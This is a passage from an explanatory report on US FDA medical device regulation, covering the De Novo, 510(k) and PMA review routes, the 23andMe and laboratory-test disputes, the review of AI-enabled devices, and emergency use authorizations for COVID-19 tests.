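The pillow company would probably first ask the FDA's reviewers what evidence they want, as the agency recommends, and then send its request electronically. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* lists the contents, including a device description, laboratory tests, any relevant clinical data, and a comparison of probable benefits and risks. The company must also propose a class and explain why that class's controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. If it proposes class II, it must suggest the special controls. The first company to sell such a pillow therefore helps draft the rules that later competitors must follow. It knows the product best, but it may be tempted to suggest controls that its own pillow meets easily and a rival's would not.

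The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. A review day is a calendar day on which the request is not on hold, so the real wait can be much longer. Suppose the pillow request arrives on 4 January 2027:

| Date | What happens | Review days used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 January | The FDA receives the request and the clock starts | 0 |
| 19 January | Deadline for checking that the file is complete | 15 |
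| 15 March | The FDA asks for more information and puts the request on hold | 70 |
| 11 September | The company answers on the last permitted day | 70 |
| 30 November | The FDA reaches its 150-day goal | 150 |

The FDA would have met its goal, and the company would have waited 330 days. The agency can avoid a hold by settling smaller problems informally while the review continues. If it puts the request on hold, the company has 180 days to answer every point and cannot get an extension. If the company misses the deadline, the request ends and the company has to start again.

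If the FDA has not finished its initial check after 15 days, it automatically accepts the request for review. But if it misses the 150-day goal, the pillow stays off the market, because the device remains in class III until the agency grants the request. Under the 1938 drug law, Kelsey had to keep stopping the review clock to prevent a sale, whereas a De Novo reviewer who needs more time can miss the goal without allowing one. This protects patients better, but a company can do little about a slow reviewer except complain.

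If the FDA declines the request, it must give written reasons. The company can then collect more evidence and submit a new request, or apply for full approval. If the FDA grants the request, the company can sell the pillow, and the agency creates a new category for vibrating pillows of this kind. It publishes the classification and any special controls in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Since 2010 it has also published summaries of the evidence behind these decisions.

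A second company with a similar pillow can now submit a 510(k) using the first as its predicate. It already knows which controls apply and has a summary of the evidence that persuaded the FDA. Each successful request therefore creates a review route for later companies with similar products, which a private exemption for one product would not do. It also means the first company pays for something its competitors can use.

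### What the routes require and cost

Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval, or PMA. The company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. A comparison with an older product is not enough. In all three routes, the device stays off the market until the FDA decides in the company's favour, unless the FDA issues a separate emergency use authorization.

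| | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of device | Has a lawful equivalent; usually class II | New type of low or moderate risk | Class III |
| What the company must show | Substantial equivalence to a named device | General or special controls are enough, and probable benefits outweigh probable risks | The device is safe and effective |
| Standard fee, October 2026 to September 2027 | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
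| Small-business fee | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |
| Submissions, fiscal year 2025 | 4,151 | 69 | 581, including three kinds of supplement for approved devices |

The first pillow company pays more than six times what the second pays, unless it qualifies for the small-business rate. But the fees are small compared with the cost of gathering evidence. If the survey figures are even roughly right, the standard PMA fee is less than 1% of what a company spends to get a class III device approved.

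The fees pay for part of the FDA's review work, and in return the agency accepts performance goals. It reports that it met or was on track to meet 46 of 48 goals for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. The FDA negotiates these terms with the device industry every five years, while also consulting patients, consumer groups and scientists. The arrangement gives the FDA a steady income and a reason to be prompt, but it also gives companies a regular say in how the agency reviews them. The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would reduce submission fees. It would also give De Novo applicants a meeting with reviewers in the first 30 days and more time to fix deficiencies.

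### After the device goes on sale

After clearance or approval, a device's maker must still follow the controls for its class and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Makers of PMA devices also send periodic reports, for which the FDA charges $22,286 a year. The FDA receives more than two million reports annually of suspected deaths, injuries and malfunctions, according to MedTech Intelligence's *The 510(k) Pathway in 2026*.

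When a device turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer nearly always starts the recall. According to MedTech Intelligence's summary of a December 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, manufacturers voluntarily began all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA has used its power to order a recall only four times since 1990. Companies may cooperate because they know the FDA has this power, so it may be useful even though it is rarely used. The GAO also found that 73.9% of the FDA's formal recall closures, which confirm that the company has fixed the problem, were late. It blamed delays in the FDA's oversight on shortages of staff and resources.

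Recall counts alone are a poor way to compare the review routes. The 510(k) would almost certainly have the most recalls, because it handles far more devices than the others. A fair comparison would divide recalls by the number of devices in use and account for the higher risk of injury from a defect in a class III device. A recall can also be a sign that monitoring works, since a company that never looks for defects will have few recalls.

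Changing a device can require another review. The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker of a PMA device has to file a supplement, and the FDA charges from $10,188 for a 30-day notice to $509,386 for a panel-track supplement, which is for the most substantial changes. These rules are workable for a hip implant, which may stay the same for years, but they are a poor fit for software, whose makers might want to correct errors every few weeks.

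A company can include a predetermined change control plan when it first submits its device to the FDA. The plan describes specific changes the company expects to make later, how it will test each one, and what result the changed device must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

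For example, a plan for a program that measures heart size in ultrasound scans might let the company retrain the program for a new brand of scanner, provided that its average error on a fixed set of test images stays below a stated limit. The plan would not let the company add a function that diagnoses heart failure, because this is a new use with new risks. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

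In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for such plans in machine-learning devices. Kim sees the FDA's approach to updates as part of a wider shift from testing devices before sale to monitoring them afterwards, and he doubts that the agency monitors them well enough. The auditors' findings on recalls support that doubt. A well-written plan keeps one important feature of prior review, since the company has to commit to a test before it knows the result. However, the company runs the test itself, and the FDA may not see the result until something goes wrong. A plan is also useful only for changes that someone can foresee and define.

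### Why the first product of its kind waits longer

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a type spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months, in the FDA approval process than the devices that followed it. The data covered high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). These figures imply a wait of roughly 28 months for the first device and 21 for a follower. Stern put the cost of the extra delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

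Drugs show the opposite pattern, though a much weaker one. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern 2014), the thesis in which the study first appeared, cites earlier research in which the second drug in a market waited just over a week longer than the first.

Reviewers' unfamiliarity with new technology does not seem to explain the device delay. Stern tested this with devices that used familiar technology but had a new product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to stop dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it gave some later models a new code because their design had changed, for example by using two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Reviewers knew the technology well by then, but the first device under a new code still took longer. Once Stern accounted for whether a device was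 the first in its code, whether its technology was new did not help to explain the wait.

Knowing what a good application looked like did seem to matter. After the FDA published objective guidelines for evaluating a type of device, it approved later devices of that type faster. The guidelines may not explain the whole improvement, since the agency probably publishes them at about the time its reviewers become comfortable with a type. The study also covers only approved devices, so it leaves out companies that gave up. But the finding suggests that a regulator could save months on a new kind of product by deciding early what evidence it wants and publishing those requirements, even before its staff fully understand the product.

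Long waits are hardest on companies with little money. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. In fiscal year 2025, however, 81% of De Novo applicants qualified as small businesses, compared with 51% of 510(k) applicants. Small companies are evidently willing to go first when the route is cheap enough. Both findings can be true because the FDA's definition of a small business differs from Stern's definition of a financially constrained firm, and De Novo devices are less risky than those in Stern's study.

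### What happened when devices moved to a lower class

If review is expensive, relaxing it should lead to more products, and perhaps more injuries. Rogers tested both predictions by studying types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower class. He compared each with similar types that had stayed in their class, before and after the change, and repeated the comparison with three different control groups. The types that moved had followed similar trends to the others before the change, which makes it more likely that the change of class caused any later differences.

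The FDA moved twelve device types from class III to class II on its own initiative, so that companies could use the 510(k) in place of PMA. Patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the control group. The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, from about one every ten years to about seven. The least experienced companies responded most, which fits Stern's account of a process that is hard to navigate without practice.

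Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths after these moves. But with only twelve device types, his study could easily have missed a real increase, and his preferred comparison suggested a worrying rise in hospitalizations.

More surprisingly, after devices moved from class II to class I, where most devices need no review, hospitalizations linked to them fell by 61% to 71% relative to the control groups. Deaths appeared to fall too, but they were so rare to begin with that the estimate is uncertain. Prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, or by about 13% when human specialists, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

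Rogers thinks the fear of lawsuits explains the improvement in safety. In the 1990s, companies with FDA clearance could often use it as a defence in court, and they lost this defence when their devices moved to class I. Two results support this explanation. Safety improved most among large companies, which have more to lose in court, as Shavell's work on firms that cannot pay damages would predict. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after the defence had disappeared, safety did not change. Approval can therefore do some harm if it protects a company from lawsuits when the reviewer has not thoroughly checked the product.

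The exact figures should be treated with caution because they changed between drafts of Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators*. The increase in new entrants after a move from class II to class I was 200% in the 2023 draft and is 72% in the 2025 draft, though the direction of the main results stayed the same. The FDA selected device types that it considered relatively safe, so the results do not show what would happen if it relaxed review for randomly chosen devices.

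The effect of moving a device type to a lower class depended heavily on the type's age. Rogers estimated that moving a type from class III to class II tended to make the outcomes of reported incidents less serious only if the type had existed for more than about 30 years. For moves from class II to class I, the threshold was about 63 years. For younger types, where people were still discovering how the devices could fail, the estimates pointed towards more harm. More than 80% of class III types are more than 30 years old, and Rogers concludes that many of them could safely move to a lower class.

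De Novo puts a new type of device into a lower class from the start, without those decades of experience. The types Rogers studied all existed before De Novo, so his thresholds do not apply to it directly. But they suggest that the route is safest for products like the pillow, where reviewers can work out from the design what could go wrong, and riskier for products whose failures appear only in use.

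## When a new medical product fits no route

Few medical products should be left without a review route, because a company with a new kind of device can ask the FDA for De Novo classification. Yet the agency has spent years, and in one case decades, on products that did not seem to fit its routes. The reason was different each time, and is easier to see by considering the agency's power, route and standard in turn.

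| Product | Power to review before sale? | Suitable route? | Usable standard? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer genetic tests | Yes | Yes, De Novo | Only from 2015 | The FDA wrote standards and authorised a narrower set of tests |
| Laboratory-developed tests | The FDA claimed it; a court disagreed in 2025 | No | No | A separate law on laboratories still governs them |
| Software reviewed by company | Over products, but not over companies | No | Unproven | The pilot ended in 2022 without a new route |
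| AI-enabled devices | Yes | Yes, usually 510(k) | Weak | More than 1,200 authorised |

### Consumer genetic tests

23andMe, founded in 2006, sold a saliva kit that let people learn about their genes without seeing a doctor. By November 2013, its website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), most of these uses made the service a medical device, and 23andMe had been selling it for more than five years without authorisation for those uses.

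The FDA worried most about a few of the reports. A woman wrongly told that she had a BRCA gene variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer might have her breasts removed unnecessarily, and one who was wrongly reassured might skip screening she needed. Customers might also change their dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because of a false result.

23andMe did have a route, and the FDA had told it repeatedly that most of its uses needed either PMA or De Novo. Since July 2009 officials had held more than 14 meetings and calls with the company, commented on its study designs, and suggested labelling changes that could make some uses suitable for De Novo. The company filed two 510(k)s in 2012 but did not supply the further information the FDA requested, so the agency treated both as withdrawn. Officials had heard nothing from the company since May 2013, although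 they had noticed its new television advertisements. On 22 November the FDA told the company to stop marketing the service immediately.

Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) described 23andMe as the only substantial company left in its industry and noted that distributing an unauthorised device is a federal crime. 23andMe (2013) conceded that it had not met the FDA's expectations on timing and communication. It continued to sell ancestry information, according to UNC School of Law's *23andMe gets FDA Approval to Market Genetic Test for Bloom’s Syndrome*.

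An unauthorised product is therefore not proof of a regulatory gap, because the company may not have sent in the evidence. Checking what the regulator asked for, and whether the company could have provided it, helps to tell the difference. 23andMe evidently could, because it returned about six months later with a test for Bloom syndrome, a serious inherited disorder. The test tells healthy people whether they carry a variant they could pass on to their children.

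The company filed this as a 510(k) too, but the FDA found no predicate and converted it into a De Novo request, according to Medical Xpress' *23andMe authorized by FDA to market first direct-to-consumer genetic test* (2015). The agency received the file on 29 May 2014, as a later FDA letter (2015) records, and granted the request on 19 February 2015. On 6 April 2017 it also authorised reports on the genetic risk of ten conditions. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation* (2017) lists Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and coeliac disease among them.

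The FDA had lacked a standard for genetic tests that people would read without a doctor, so it created one by attaching special controls to the two grants. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017), a company must publish evidence of its test's accuracy and explain in plain language what the test cannot detect. Customers must opt in before they can see a result about a life-threatening disease with few or no treatments. The company must also test sample reports on untrained people of various ages and education levels. According to the order in the Federal Register (2017), at least 90% of them should normally answer correctly on each important point, such as what the test is for and what to do next. A reviewer can check this without deciding whether people in general should know their genetic risks.

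The 2017 classification excluded the kinds of test that had worried the FDA most in 2013: those that predict drug response, and those for cancer risk that might lead people to have harmful procedures. The agency authorised a limited BRCA test separately in March 2018, and a later 23andMe 510(k) used that test as its predicate. In November 2017, the FDA had already dropped the 510(k) requirement, with some exceptions, for carrier tests like the one for Bloom syndrome. De Novo let the FDA start with a narrow product and relax the requirements as it gained experience.

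### Laboratory-developed tests

A hospital laboratory that needs a test for a rare mutation may design one itself and run it on samples from its own patients. A manufacturer that sold the same test to hospitals as a kit would usually need FDA review first. For decades the FDA maintained that it had the same power over the laboratory's version, but it had a general policy of not using that power, known as enforcement discretion.

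These tests, known as laboratory-developed tests (LDTs), were always subject to some regulation. A 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), requires laboratories to hold a federal certificate, control the quality of their work and employ qualified staff. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, administers CLIA. But CLIA focuses mainly on the laboratory, and a laboratory does not need a federal reviewer's approval before using a new test on patients.

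Congress considered but did not pass the VALID Act, which would have put laboratory-developed tests under FDA oversight as part of a new category of tests. The FDA then tried to achieve something similar with a rule. On 6 May 2024 it added ten words to its definition of diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" (Gonzalez 2025, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*). The agency planned to end its enforcement discretion in five stages, according to the law firm McCarter & English. Laboratories would have faced premarket review, rules on quality systems and a duty to report harm (Mondaq, *Oversight Of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*).

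Two laboratory associations sued over the rule. Laboratories argued that it would cost more than $1 billion a year and hold back innovation (Axios, 2025), and they expected to offer fewer tests (MedTech Dive). On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. He found that Congress had created a separate framework for laboratories and that the FDA was trying to get around it but had "no authority to do so." Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes the regulation of laboratory-developed tests as one of the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades.

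The FDA formally withdrew the rule on 19 September 2025, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). The trade publication CLP describes the result as a return to enforcement discretion, which is odd because an agency can only choose not to use a power it has, and the judge had held that the FDA lacks this one. The FDA did not appeal, so no higher court has settled the question.

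Any new requirements now seem more likely to come through CLIA. In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill that would treat LDTs as medical services under CMS. It would create a public database of the tests and require laboratories to report errors that caused serious harm. Laboratories could also choose to have a recognised third party confirm that a test was valid, according to ARUP Laboratories' *Clinical Labs Review Proposed Legislation To Modernize Oversight of Lab-Developed Tests* (2026). CMS also asked for public comments by 14 September on whether to update the CLIA rules, including how laboratories should validate their own tests. The technical standards have changed little since 1992, according to National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026).

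In its comments, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which had helped to bring the lawsuit, argued that certification, accreditation and qualified staff already produce good tests. It cited surveys in which laboratories analyse standard samples and compare results, and said that LDTs in molecular pathology had performed excellently for a decade or more. The surveys are good evidence for the commonly tested substances they cover, but weaker evidence for a new test that only one laboratory offers. A review before use would be most likely to catch problems in tests of that kind.

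### Software and the company behind it

Reviewing each product individually works poorly for software because developers change it often. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme called Pre-Cert that assessed the company instead. Companies that showed they built and monitored software well would get faster reviews of their products.

According to Kim, the FDA chose nine companies that it considered excellent in areas such as patient safety, cybersecurity and product quality. This approach is attractive because a good development process carries over to the next version of the software, whereas a product review may be out of date within weeks. But a careful company can still release a bad product, particularly in a medical field that is new to it. Kim describes the pilot as partly replacing safety assessments with good company culture.

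Selecting only excellent companies also limited what the FDA could learn. To be useful as a regulatory system, Pre-Cert had to identify companies that did not deserve a faster review, and a pilot with nine strong companies could hardly test whether it could.

The pilot also had a more immediate legal problem. Device law authorizes the FDA to make decisions about devices, and some senators complained that the pilot exceeded the agency's powers. By the time the pilot ended in 2022, the FDA had conceded that it needed new legislation to replace a decision about a product with a decision about a company.

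Congress did help with a smaller version of the same problem in 2022, when it gave the FDA express authority to approve predetermined change control plans. Review under these plans still focuses on one product, which probably made them easier to fit into the existing law.

### AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled devices, as the FDA calls them, use models that learn from data, for example to find signs of a stroke in a brain scan. The agency authorised 18 of them in 2016 and 235 in 2024. In 2026, Kim counted 1,247 authorised devices, of which 1,195 (96%) had come through the 510(k) route. Only 16 (1.3%) were in class III, compared with 22% of all the reviewed devices that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2024.

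These figures do not look like a regulatory gap, since products are plainly getting through. The difficulty is with the standard. Substantial equivalence may let through good and bad AI devices alike. (Kim's figures cover only authorised devices, so they do not show how many the FDA turned away.)

Comparing a new device's technology with its predicate's makes sense for a catheter, because a catheter's width and material largely determine how it behaves. An AI model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its design, because the model learns it in training. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers retrained BERT, a widely used language model, several times with different random starting values in its last layer. The resulting models' accuracy differed by tens of percentage points. Two AI devices could therefore have the same design and purpose but very different accuracy.

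Many AI devices also have predicates that do not use AI. WRDensity, a program authorised in 2020 that assesses breast density from scans, has a chain of predicates going back to at least 1991. Most of the largest product categories are also older than the technology. The five categories with the most AI devices contain nearly half of all AI devices, and according to Kim none has special controls written for AI.

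Testing on new patients would reveal more than comparing designs. A 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, which Kim cites, looked at 86 AI systems for radiology and found that 70 were less accurate on data from outside their original source. Accuracy fell by 5% or less for about half the systems, but by more than 20% for a few, so a hospital that relied on the developer's figures could badly overestimate a system's accuracy. Yet a 2024 study found that only 3% of authorised AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial, and another study that year found that more than half of the validation studies behind these devices did not report a sample size.

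However, a company may have tested its device without publishing the results, and the FDA can ask for performance data in a 510(k). Kim's argument also relies on a lack of safety evidence, and he does not show that AI devices have injured patients more often than other devices. His figures are a good reason to demand better evidence, but they do not establish that most of the 1,247 devices are unsafe.

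### Kim's proposed reforms

Kim's most modest proposal is to change the definition of substantial equivalence. An AI device could claim a predicate only if it performed at least as well on a recent set of cases that its developers had not used in training. This would not require a full clinical trial, but the predicate would have to do the same job, so a program that detects tumours could no longer rely on one that only adjusts image brightness. More companies would presumably have to use De Novo, which costs more but would produce new categories with suitable controls.

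He would also let the FDA refuse a 510(k) because of what the device could do beyond its stated purpose. For example, some stroke software is authorised only to move urgent scans to the front of a doctor's queue, but to do this it must in effect recognise a stroke. If its alerts are usually right, doctors may start to treat them as a diagnosis, although nobody has tested the software for that use.

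A more radical option is to regulate medical AI as a drug. Researchers often cannot predict a drug's effects from its chemistry, so they have to test it on people. Kim thinks AI models are similar. But the FDA's drug centre would have to acquire expertise in AI, and most products would also contain ordinary software, which the device centre oversees. He therefore prefers a new FDA centre for medical AI in the long run. After the staff cuts of 2025, he doubts this is a high priority for the agency, but he thinks it may be politically viable because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also calls for better evaluation of AI.

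The FDA may not need to wait for any of these. At least one class II category already has thorough special controls relevant to AI. Similar controls for the five largest categories would cover nearly half the devices, and the agency could probably introduce them under its existing powers.

### Devices built on generative models

A generative model produces new text or images, whereas most of the diagnostic programs discussed above give one of a few possible answers. No rule bars a device that uses such a model from the ordinary routes, and a company without a predicate could request De Novo. But reviewers would find the device hard to test, because a program that writes a full report on a scan could make a mistake in any sentence, while one that reports only whether the scan shows bleeding can be right or wrong in only a few ways.

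The stated purpose also does less to limit how these devices are used. A model sold to summarise medical records may well be able to suggest a treatment, and a busy doctor may ask it to. Kim's proposal to consider a device's other abilities would matter most here, but it would also be hardest to apply, because nearly every generative model can do more than its maker intends.

Because device law depends on intended use, a developer can sometimes avoid it by not offering the product for a medical purpose. If one company advertised a model for diagnosis and another sold the same model as a general assistant, they could face very different rules.

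### What a regulator can do without emergency powers

Stretching an existing category to cover the new product is usually the quickest response, because the regulator already has the power and the staff, and companies know the procedure. This works well if the new product is likely to fail in the same ways as the old ones. It is riskier if the product fails differently, as AI can, and the problem may go unnoticed because the regulator can still process applications as usual. A regulator that does this should therefore test some of the products it has already cleared, to see whether its standard separates good ones from bad ones.

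Declining to enforce is reasonable when the burden of review would outweigh the harm it prevents. This may well have been true of laboratory tests when a hospital used them on a small number of its own patients. But such a policy can outlast the conditions that justified it, and companies invest on the assumption that it will continue. It also penalises competitors that do go through review, such as test kit manufacturers. The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator should get its authority confirmed early, while there is less at stake. The regulator could also announce in advance what would end the policy, such as reaching a certain number of patients a year.

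Informal warnings include letters to companies, guidance and public statements about what the regulator may do next. The legal scholar Tim Wu has defended such "agency threats" as a sensible way to regulate a fast-changing industry when the regulator does not yet know enough to write a good rule. The 23andMe case supports him to some extent. The FDA stopped one company's most worrying reports without writing a rule for the whole industry, and the company soon returned with a proper application. But the letter was effective because the company had a legal duty, which the FDA could have enforced by seizing the kits or asking a court for an injunction. A similar letter to a hospital laboratory would now be much less effective.

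Another legal scholar, Nathan Cortez, objects that agencies can go on relying on threats and guidance long after they should have made binding rules. His best example is medical software, for which the FDA published a draft policy in 1987 and revised it in 1989. Kim, drawing on Cortez's work, says that the decades of non-binding guidance that followed did little in practice about the complexity of software, even though faulty software in the Therac-25 had already killed patients. Warnings also give the public no opportunity to comment, and other companies have to guess how they apply. A fixed expiry date for threats and guidance would keep most of the benefits Wu describes and force the agency to decide whether it wants a rule.

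Building a new route is the best choice when many similar products are likely to follow, because later companies can reuse the standard. It takes longer, and the first company bears much of the cost. The regulator also needs the legal power to do it, which was a problem for both Pre-Cert and the 2024 laboratory rule. A pilot can still be worthwhile if it gives lawmakers evidence about what to change, but the regulator should ask them for that power before companies depend on the new arrangement.

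Even when a review route exists, setting a standard for a new product takes time. The FDA took about nine months on each of 23andMe's first two De Novo requests, although the law allows it 120 days. That delay may be acceptable for a test of inherited risk, but not for a test that hospitals need in the first weeks of an epidemic.

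## Emergency powers in medical device law, and how to leave them

When hospitals need a test within weeks, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), a power it has had since 2004. An EUA lets a company sell a medical product that has not gone through ordinary review. The agency's strongest power in the opposite direction is the device ban, which takes a type of device off the market. The FDA can attach many kinds of conditions to an EUA, but a federal court held in 2021 that it could only ban a device completely or not at all.

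### How an emergency use authorization works

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires the government to declare an emergency on one of four grounds before the FDA can authorise a product for emergency use. The homeland security secretary can find a heightened risk of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, and the defense secretary can find a similar threat to American forces. The health secretary can find a public health emergency that affects national security or the health of Americans abroad. The fourth ground is a "material threat" that the government has identified under a separate law. For the first three, a significant potential for an emergency is enough.

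The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations. This is separate from the better-known declaration of a public health emergency, and it can stay in force after that one ends. Once it is in place, the FDA can authorise a particular product if it concludes that:

1. the disease is serious or life-threatening;
2. it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product may be effective in diagnosing, treating or preventing the disease;
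3. the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks; and
4. there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The second requirement is much easier to meet than the standard for premarket approval, under which a company must give reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective. For an EUA, the FDA needs only good reason to believe that the product may work. The agency must consider any clinical trials, but it can authorise a product without them. Because the fourth requirement includes the word "available", an approved ventilator that no hospital can buy should not stop the FDA from authorising another.

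The FDA attaches conditions to make up for the weaker evidence. As far as practicable, it must ensure that doctors and patients know that the product has only an emergency authorization, what its significant risks are, and how much is unknown about those risks. Patients must also know that they can refuse it. The manufacturer has to keep records, and someone has to monitor and report harmful effects. The FDA can also limit who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it. For example, it could allow a new breathing device only in intensive care units, where staff would quickly notice if it failed.

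An EUA lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The agency can revoke it if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the four requirements, or if doing so would protect public health or safety. Patients already using the product can continue if their doctors find it necessary. The law sets no fixed expiry date, but once an EUA has lasted more than a year, the government must tell the company in writing what obstacles remain to ordinary approval and what each side should do about them. Courts have little role because the statute leaves these decisions to the agencies' discretion.

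### How the first COVID-19 tests were delayed

On 4 February 2020, the health secretary issued the declaration for COVID-19 tests. The same day, the FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The FDA had received the complete request only a day earlier, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

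The declaration also had the unhelpful side effect of restricting laboratory-developed tests. The FDA was usually lenient towards these tests, but that leniency did not cover tests for a declared emergency. A university hospital that had developed its own COVID-19 test now needed an EUA before using it on patients.

The CDC sent its test to 115 laboratories. On 10 February it told the FDA that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with one of the test's four components, and two days later the number had reached 26. Some also had trouble with a second component. The FDA assumed that dozens of laboratories were still testing until it saw media reports that suggested otherwise. It asked the CDC on 21 February and learned that only seven were. The FDA immediately sent an official to inspect the CDC's laboratories, and the official concluded that the design was sound but that contamination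 during manufacture had spoiled the test.

Nobody else had an authorised test. Developers first had to validate a test by showing that it gave correct results on samples whose status they already knew, but in February few could get samples from patients. Many laboratories also did not know that they could apply for an EUA. On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests immediately. Two days later the FDA allowed laboratories to run the CDC's test without the component that had caused most of the trouble.

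On 29 February the FDA authorised a test from New York State's health department and announced that qualified laboratories could start using their own tests before receiving an EUA. For the previous 25 days, the CDC's test had been the only authorised one in the country.

It is hard to tell how much of this delay the EUA requirement caused. Seven laboratories told the FDA within a week that they were starting, so the requirement had probably held back at least a few that were ready. The total grew to 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. But the FDA also relaxed its evidence requirements on 29 February, and samples became easier to get in March, so some of these laboratories could not have started earlier under any rule. The HHS Office of Inspector General puts more emphasis on the lack of a federal plan in case the CDC's test failed.

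Even so, a power that Congress created to speed up access had made the rules stricter for products that the FDA normally left alone. Before declaring an emergency, officials should check which relevant products people can already use and whether they will still be able to use them afterwards. (After the 2025 judgment on laboratory-developed tests, it is doubtful that the FDA could impose the same requirement on laboratories again.)

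The FDA could also increase supply without waiving review. It amended the CDC's existing authorization so that outside contractors could manufacture the test, and it encouraged the CDC to let any laboratory use the resulting kits. More than a million tests went out in the first week of March. The FDA also let other developers rely on the CDC's design and data to show that their tests performed comparably, which is how New York obtained its authorization.

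### What looser rules did to test quality

The FDA issued five policies that let developers offer tests before it had reviewed them, or without any review. The policies covered diagnostic tests, which detect a current infection, and serology tests, which detect antibodies from a past one.

| Date in 2020 | Tests covered | What the policy required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 February | Diagnostic tests made by qualified laboratories | Validate the test, notify the FDA, and request an EUA within 15 business days |
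| 16 March | Diagnostic tests from commercial manufacturers | The same |
| 16 March (12 March in New York) | Tests made and used by qualified laboratories within a state | The state notifies the FDA and oversees the tests itself |
| 16 March | Serology tests from any developer | Validate the test, notify the FDA and give users certain information; no EUA needed |
| 4 May | Serology tests from commercial manufacturers | Validate the test, notify the FDA, and request an EUA within 10 business days |

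Of the seven laboratories that came forward in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and the FDA found design or validation problems in three others. It later analysed 125 EUA requests for laboratories' own diagnostic tests and found such problems in 82. A validation problem can be a lack of data about a test that works, so some of these tests may have been accurate, but nobody knows how many patients received false results. A laboratory could use its test for weeks or months before the FDA looked at it, and during that time it did not have to report performance problems, as an EUA usually requires.

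Commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests mostly ignored the offer to start selling before they had an emergency use authorization (EUA). One that accepted found that insurers would not pay for a test without an EUA, and an EUA also brought some protection from lawsuits. Authorization was therefore useful to manufacturers even when they could legally sell without it, much like the FDA letters that food companies show to cautious customers.

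The policy on serology tests caused the most trouble. The FDA had few staff to spare and thought these tests would mainly be useful for research, so it concentrated on diagnostic tests. By the end of April, manufacturers had put 164 serology tests on the market under the policy. Some tests performed badly, and some manufacturers falsely claimed that their tests could diagnose a current infection or had FDA approval. When the agency tightened the policy on 4 May, it had reviewed only 12 serology tests.

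Even a low false positive rate is a serious problem when few people have had the disease. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 20 have had COVID-19. A test correctly identifies 18 of them (90%) but also gives false positives to 49 of the other 980 (5%). Almost three-quarters of the people who test positive would be wrong to think they had some immunity. If the false positive rate were 1%, there would be only about 10 false positives, and most positive results would be correct.

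A company may not discover this difference in a hurried study of its own test. The FDA mostly reviews other people's results, but in April it arranged for laboratories at the National Cancer Institute to test commercial serology products, and it used the data in its decisions. By early 2021 it had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for serology tests evaluated there lacked adequate performance data. Manufacturers that chose not to request an EUA under the May policy had to suspend distribution, and by November the FDA had removed 167 serology tests from its list of tests that could stay on the market. FDA officials have since called the March policy flawed.

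The FDA might have avoided some of this with more reviewers. Its microbiology staff usually handle about 100 test applications a year, but in the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 EUA requests a month. The lower evidence standard did not make them quick to review. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revisions, and at first the FDA worked through every request, however poor. It began setting priorities in May but did not finalise the policy until October, by which time some developers had waited five months or more to learn that it would not review their tests.

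Many of the applicants were also new to FDA review. Among developers who answered the watchdog's survey, 20 of the 22 who had been through both an EUA and ordinary device review got an EUA for their first COVID-19 test, compared with 64 of the 159 who had been through neither. The survey had only 237 respondents and is not representative of all developers. Most respondents found the FDA's application templates helpful, but the agency revised one of them six times by the end of May. A developer who validated a test on artificial samples, as one version recommended, could later learn that the FDA now wanted patient samples.

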